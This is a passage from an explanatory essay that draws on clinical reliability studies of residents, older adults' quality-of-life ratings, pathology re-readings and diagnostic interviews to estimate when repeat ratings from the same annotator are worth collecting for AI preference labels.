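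The distinction matters for A-or-B labels because an annotator's general leniency cancels out when they compare two responses. A larger clinical study, *Dependability of Entrustable Professional Activity Portfolios in Otorhinolaryngology Residency* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of how much might cancel. It analysed 45,526 ratings, made by 448 raters, of how much supervision 466 ear, nose and throat residents in Taiwan needed in specific clinical encounters. Many raters assessed several residents, so the researchers could estimate leniency (10.8% of the variance) separately from disagreement about particular residents (10.4%).

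If the rater variance in Indiana also divided about equally, removing leniency would halve the cost threshold. Combining this with the two-way split gives:

| Form of the score | Threshold with all rater variance | Threshold without leniency |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average of up to seven items | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Above or below average | 2.3 | 1.3 |

These conversions are hypothetical, but they show how the same clinical judgements could justify repeats much more often if they were expressed as preference labels.

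Chen and colleagues' own data already have a low threshold. The residual, which includes differences between encounters and unexplained error, is the largest component at 40.1%. Counting it as occasion variance and combining the two rater components gives a threshold of about 1.1. Unlimited ratings from one rater would then be equivalent to single ratings from 2.9 raters, more than twice the figure in Indiana.

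Several differences between the studies could explain this. The residents received a single five-level score for each encounter instead of an average of several items. They also became more independent over training. Expected scores for most tasks rise from 2 in the first year of residency to 5 in the last, and the records cover almost four years. The model has no term for time, so some of this progress probably ends up in the residual. Case difficulty explains little of the residual. More complex cases scored 0.34 points lower on average, but adjusting for complexity reduced the residual only from 40.1% to 39.1%.

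*Reliability test of a smartphone-based measurement tool* used 356,038 evaluations of 4,616 surgical trainees in the United States and found consistently less variance between faculty raters than between trainees.

More specific criteria can reduce disagreement between raters. Nielsen, Jensen and O'Neill (2015), in *Clinical assessment of transthoracic echocardiography skills*, had nine physicians perform heart ultrasound scans on the same three patients, and two raters scored all 27 scans. With an overall rating, disagreement about particular physicians accounted for about 10% of the variance. With a detailed checklist, it accounted for 2%, and the share due to real differences between physicians rose from 67% to 89%. Two raters are too few to generalize from with much confidence. Preference labeling could similarly replace "Which response is better?" with questions about accuracy, clarity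 and so on. That could make labels more reliable, but the questions might miss something that matters to people's overall preference.

Some clinical results that seem to support repeat ratings come from using new raters. *Measuring medical students' professional competencies in a problem-based curriculum* (Kassab, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports a projected coefficient of 0.71 for "one rater for five occasions". Its model treats the raters on each occasion as different people, so the coefficient describes five people who each rate once.

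### Older adults and their proxies

Quality-of-life ratings are closer to preferences because they ask for a personal view. *Reliability of health-related quality-of-life assessments made by older adults and significant others* (Bravo, Sene and Arcand, 2017) reports a study of 235 people aged 70 or over in Quebec, each with a proxy who would make medical decisions for them if necessary. The older adults rated their quality of life from "excellent" to "unbearable" in their current health and in three imagined states. In a separate room, the proxies tried to predict those ratings. The researchers repeated the interviews three months later and again six months after that, and 183 pairs completed all three.

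The agreement figures below are intraclass correlations. The variance columns regroup the paper's components in the way that Kreiter and colleagues map a crossed design onto a nested one, with the residual counted as occasion variance:

| Health state | Self-agreement, older adults | Self-agreement, proxies | Agreement within pairs, by interview | Rater variance | Occasion variance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
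| Current health | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.38–0.51 | 0.139 | 0.253 |
| Mild to moderate stroke | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.16–0.26 | 0.096 | 0.423 |
| Incurable brain cancer | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.01–0.23 | 0.066 | 0.277 |
| Severe dementia | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.02–0.12 | 0.049 | 0.155 |

Bravo and colleagues conclude that the rater had more influence than the occasion, but in the regrouped components, occasion variance is larger than rater variance for all four states. The results differ because of the residual, which accounts for 38–68% of the variance. They leave it out of the comparison because they can't tell whether it comes from an interaction of person, rater and occasion or from unexplained error. In a nested study, it would be part of occasion variance.

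Including it makes sense when deciding whether to collect repeats, because another rating from the same person would help average it out. Bravo and colleagues' conclusion is therefore compatible with a large benefit from repeats.

Correlations can be low even when people mostly agree. For severe dementia, 70% of pairs gave identical ratings, yet the correlation within pairs never exceeded 0.12. Most people expected a very poor quality of life in that state, so ratings varied little from person to person.

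This study is an imperfect model for adding annotators, because the older adult gave an opinion and the proxy tried to guess it. There would be no reason to average the two if the older adult could answer for themselves. The study is a better model for personalisation, where the useful extra ratings are repeats from the person concerned. For the stroke scenario, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts that averaging three ratings from an older adult would raise reliability from 0.41 to 0.68.

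### Second readings of the same slide

A pathologist's slide, like a labelled text, stays the same between readings. Jackson, Frederick and colleagues (2016), in *Diagnostic Reproducibility*, tested what happens when pathologists see the same breast biopsy twice. Pathologists from eight US states interpreted 60 specimens, one slide per case. The two readings were at least nine months apart, long enough to make detailed memories unlikely.

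*Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, a later study of an imaging method, reports that pathologists agreed with their own earlier readings 92% of the time for invasive cancer, 84% for ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts) and 53% for benign tissue with atypical cells. It gives the interval between readings as six months, but the figures appear to refer to the same experiment.

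Even trained professionals don't always judge an unchanged item consistently. They were least consistent on atypia, a borderline category, much as participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were less consistent when they had found one response only "slightly better". These percentages can't be converted directly into variance components, because there were more than two diagnoses and some changes of diagnosis are more serious than others.

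Agreement between people also seems to depend on how clear the case is. *Interobserver and Intraobserver Agreement of Sonographic BIRADS Lexicon* found that observers who classified breast ultrasound images agreed more with themselves than with each other. Their agreement with each other was fair for the final categories overall, but substantial for the category that predicts cancer. They differed mainly over masses that were probably benign or merely suspicious. Annotator and occasion variance should therefore both be higher in a preference project with many close pairs than in one with obvious winners.

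### Recorded interviews and second interviews

With diagnostic interviews, researchers can compare judgements of identical evidence with judgements of new evidence about the same person. In *Psychometric Properties of the Diagnostic Interview for Sexual Dysfunctions in Women*, Schwesig, Borchardt and colleagues (2024) studied 100 women who reported sexual problems. One diagnostician interviewed each woman, another judged the recording, and a third interviewed her again about 11 days later. No diagnostician knew the others' conclusions.

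Kappa was between 0.87 and 1.00 when diagnosticians judged the same recorded interview with a woman, but between 0.66 and 0.79 when they interviewed her separately. A recording gives both diagnosticians the same answers, so anything unusual about what the woman said that day counts as a real difference between women. A second interview changes both the day and the interviewer. For the diagnosis of low sexual desire under ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, kappa fell from 1.00 to 0.66. If kappa is treated as a share of variance, differences in judging the recorded answers contributed none of the variance in this diagnosis, and holding a new interview contributed 34%.

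Schwesig and colleagues traced 92% of the mismatches between the two interviews under ICD-11, and 73% of those under DSM-5, the American psychiatric manual, to changes in what the women reported. In 16 of the 51 ICD-11 mismatches, the woman described a greater burden in the second interview, and in only one case she described a smaller burden. A shared shift like this adds to the apparent occasion variance, as it does when annotators learn between rounds. No diagnostician interviewed the same woman twice, so the study did not measure self-agreement.

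Retest results for psychiatric interviews in general are in the same range or slightly lower. *Reliability of Standardized Diagnostic Interviews in Behavioural Health*, an article from the psychological test provider NovoPsych, reports average kappas from 0.55 for psychoses without a mood disorder to 0.74 for bipolar disorder. Unlike with the ultrasound readings, the interval between interviews didn't significantly explain the differences. Epocrates quotes a 2026 study's senior author, who suggests that structured interviews work better for conditions with clear behaviours or timelines than for those that depend heavily on personal experience and interpretation.

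Annotators who compare the same two responses are in a similar position to diagnosticians who hear the same recording. But the diagnosticians had standardised training and explicit criteria, and preference annotators often have neither. The diagnosticians' near-perfect agreement is therefore a poor guide to how much annotators will agree when asked only which response is better.

### Which findings apply to preference labels

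The ratio of rater to occasion variance differs so much between the clinical studies that no single value can serve as a default for labelling:

| Ratings | Rater variance divided by occasion variance | Fixed cost of a rater, in ratings, above which a second rating is worthwhile |
|---|---:|---:|
| Kreiter and colleagues, students | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| Chen and colleagues, residents | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Bravo and colleagues, current health | 0.5 | 1.1 |
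| Bravo and colleagues, imagined health states | 0.2–0.3 | 0.5–0.6 |

Variance among Markiewicz and colleagues' annotators of social influence splits roughly into 12% for annotators and 56% for occasions, which would give a threshold of about 0.4. Single judgements of texts or imagined situations therefore seem closer to the bottom of the table than the top, although these few studies differ in too many ways to establish a rule. A labelling project that used the Indiana threshold of 6.2 could reject repeats that would have been worth paying for.

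Two other findings carry over because they hold whatever the ratio. Adding new raters from the target population is better than collecting the same number of repeat ratings, and averaging each person's ratings first is a safe default.

The Indiana figures support different advice if the target is one rater's own opinion, as it is for a personalised assistant. The 57% that came from raters would then count as signal. A single rating would have a coefficient of 0.81, and a second rating from the same rater would raise it to 0.90.
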